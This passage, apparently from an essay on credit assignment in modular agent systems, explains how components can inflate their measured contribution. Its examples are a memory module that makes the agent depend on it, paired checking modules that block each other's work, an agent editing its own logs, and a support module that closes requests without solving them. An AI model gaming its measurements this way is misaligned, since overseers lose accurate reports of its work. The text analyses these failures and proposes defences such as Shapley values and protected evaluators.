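A component can raise its measured contribution by making the rest of the system depend on it. Suppose an agent scores 70, and a new memory module converts all its notes into a format that only the module can read. The agent still scores 70. Removing the module now lowers the score to 50, so ablation measures a contribution of 20 points, even though installing the module added none. The owner can avoid this error by comparing the agent with a copy saved before the installation, which includes the notes in their original format.

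Two parts can do this for each other. Imagine two checking modules, each of which blocks any work that the other hasn't approved. The agent scores 60 with both, 60 with neither and 40 with only one. Each module's difference reward is 20, although the pair adds nothing. Shapley values avoid this error, since both are 0. Removing the two modules together would also reveal the problem, but somebody would have to suspect the pair first. This can happen without any intention to collude, because selection by difference rewards would favour such pairs if they arose.

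Components may also tamper with the measurement itself. Hayek's agents exploited any accounting errors as soon as they appeared, and a language-model agent that can edit its own logs has more ways to do so. The scores, balances and payment rules should all be inside the protected evaluator.

Even a perfect measure of what a component adds only measures what it adds to the global score the designer chose. If a support agent's score is the number of requests it closes, a module that closes every request after one reply has a large marginal contribution. It would earn a high difference reward, accumulate money in an auction and pass every check of the success-story algorithm, even as customers wrote in again with the same problem and gave it more requests to close.
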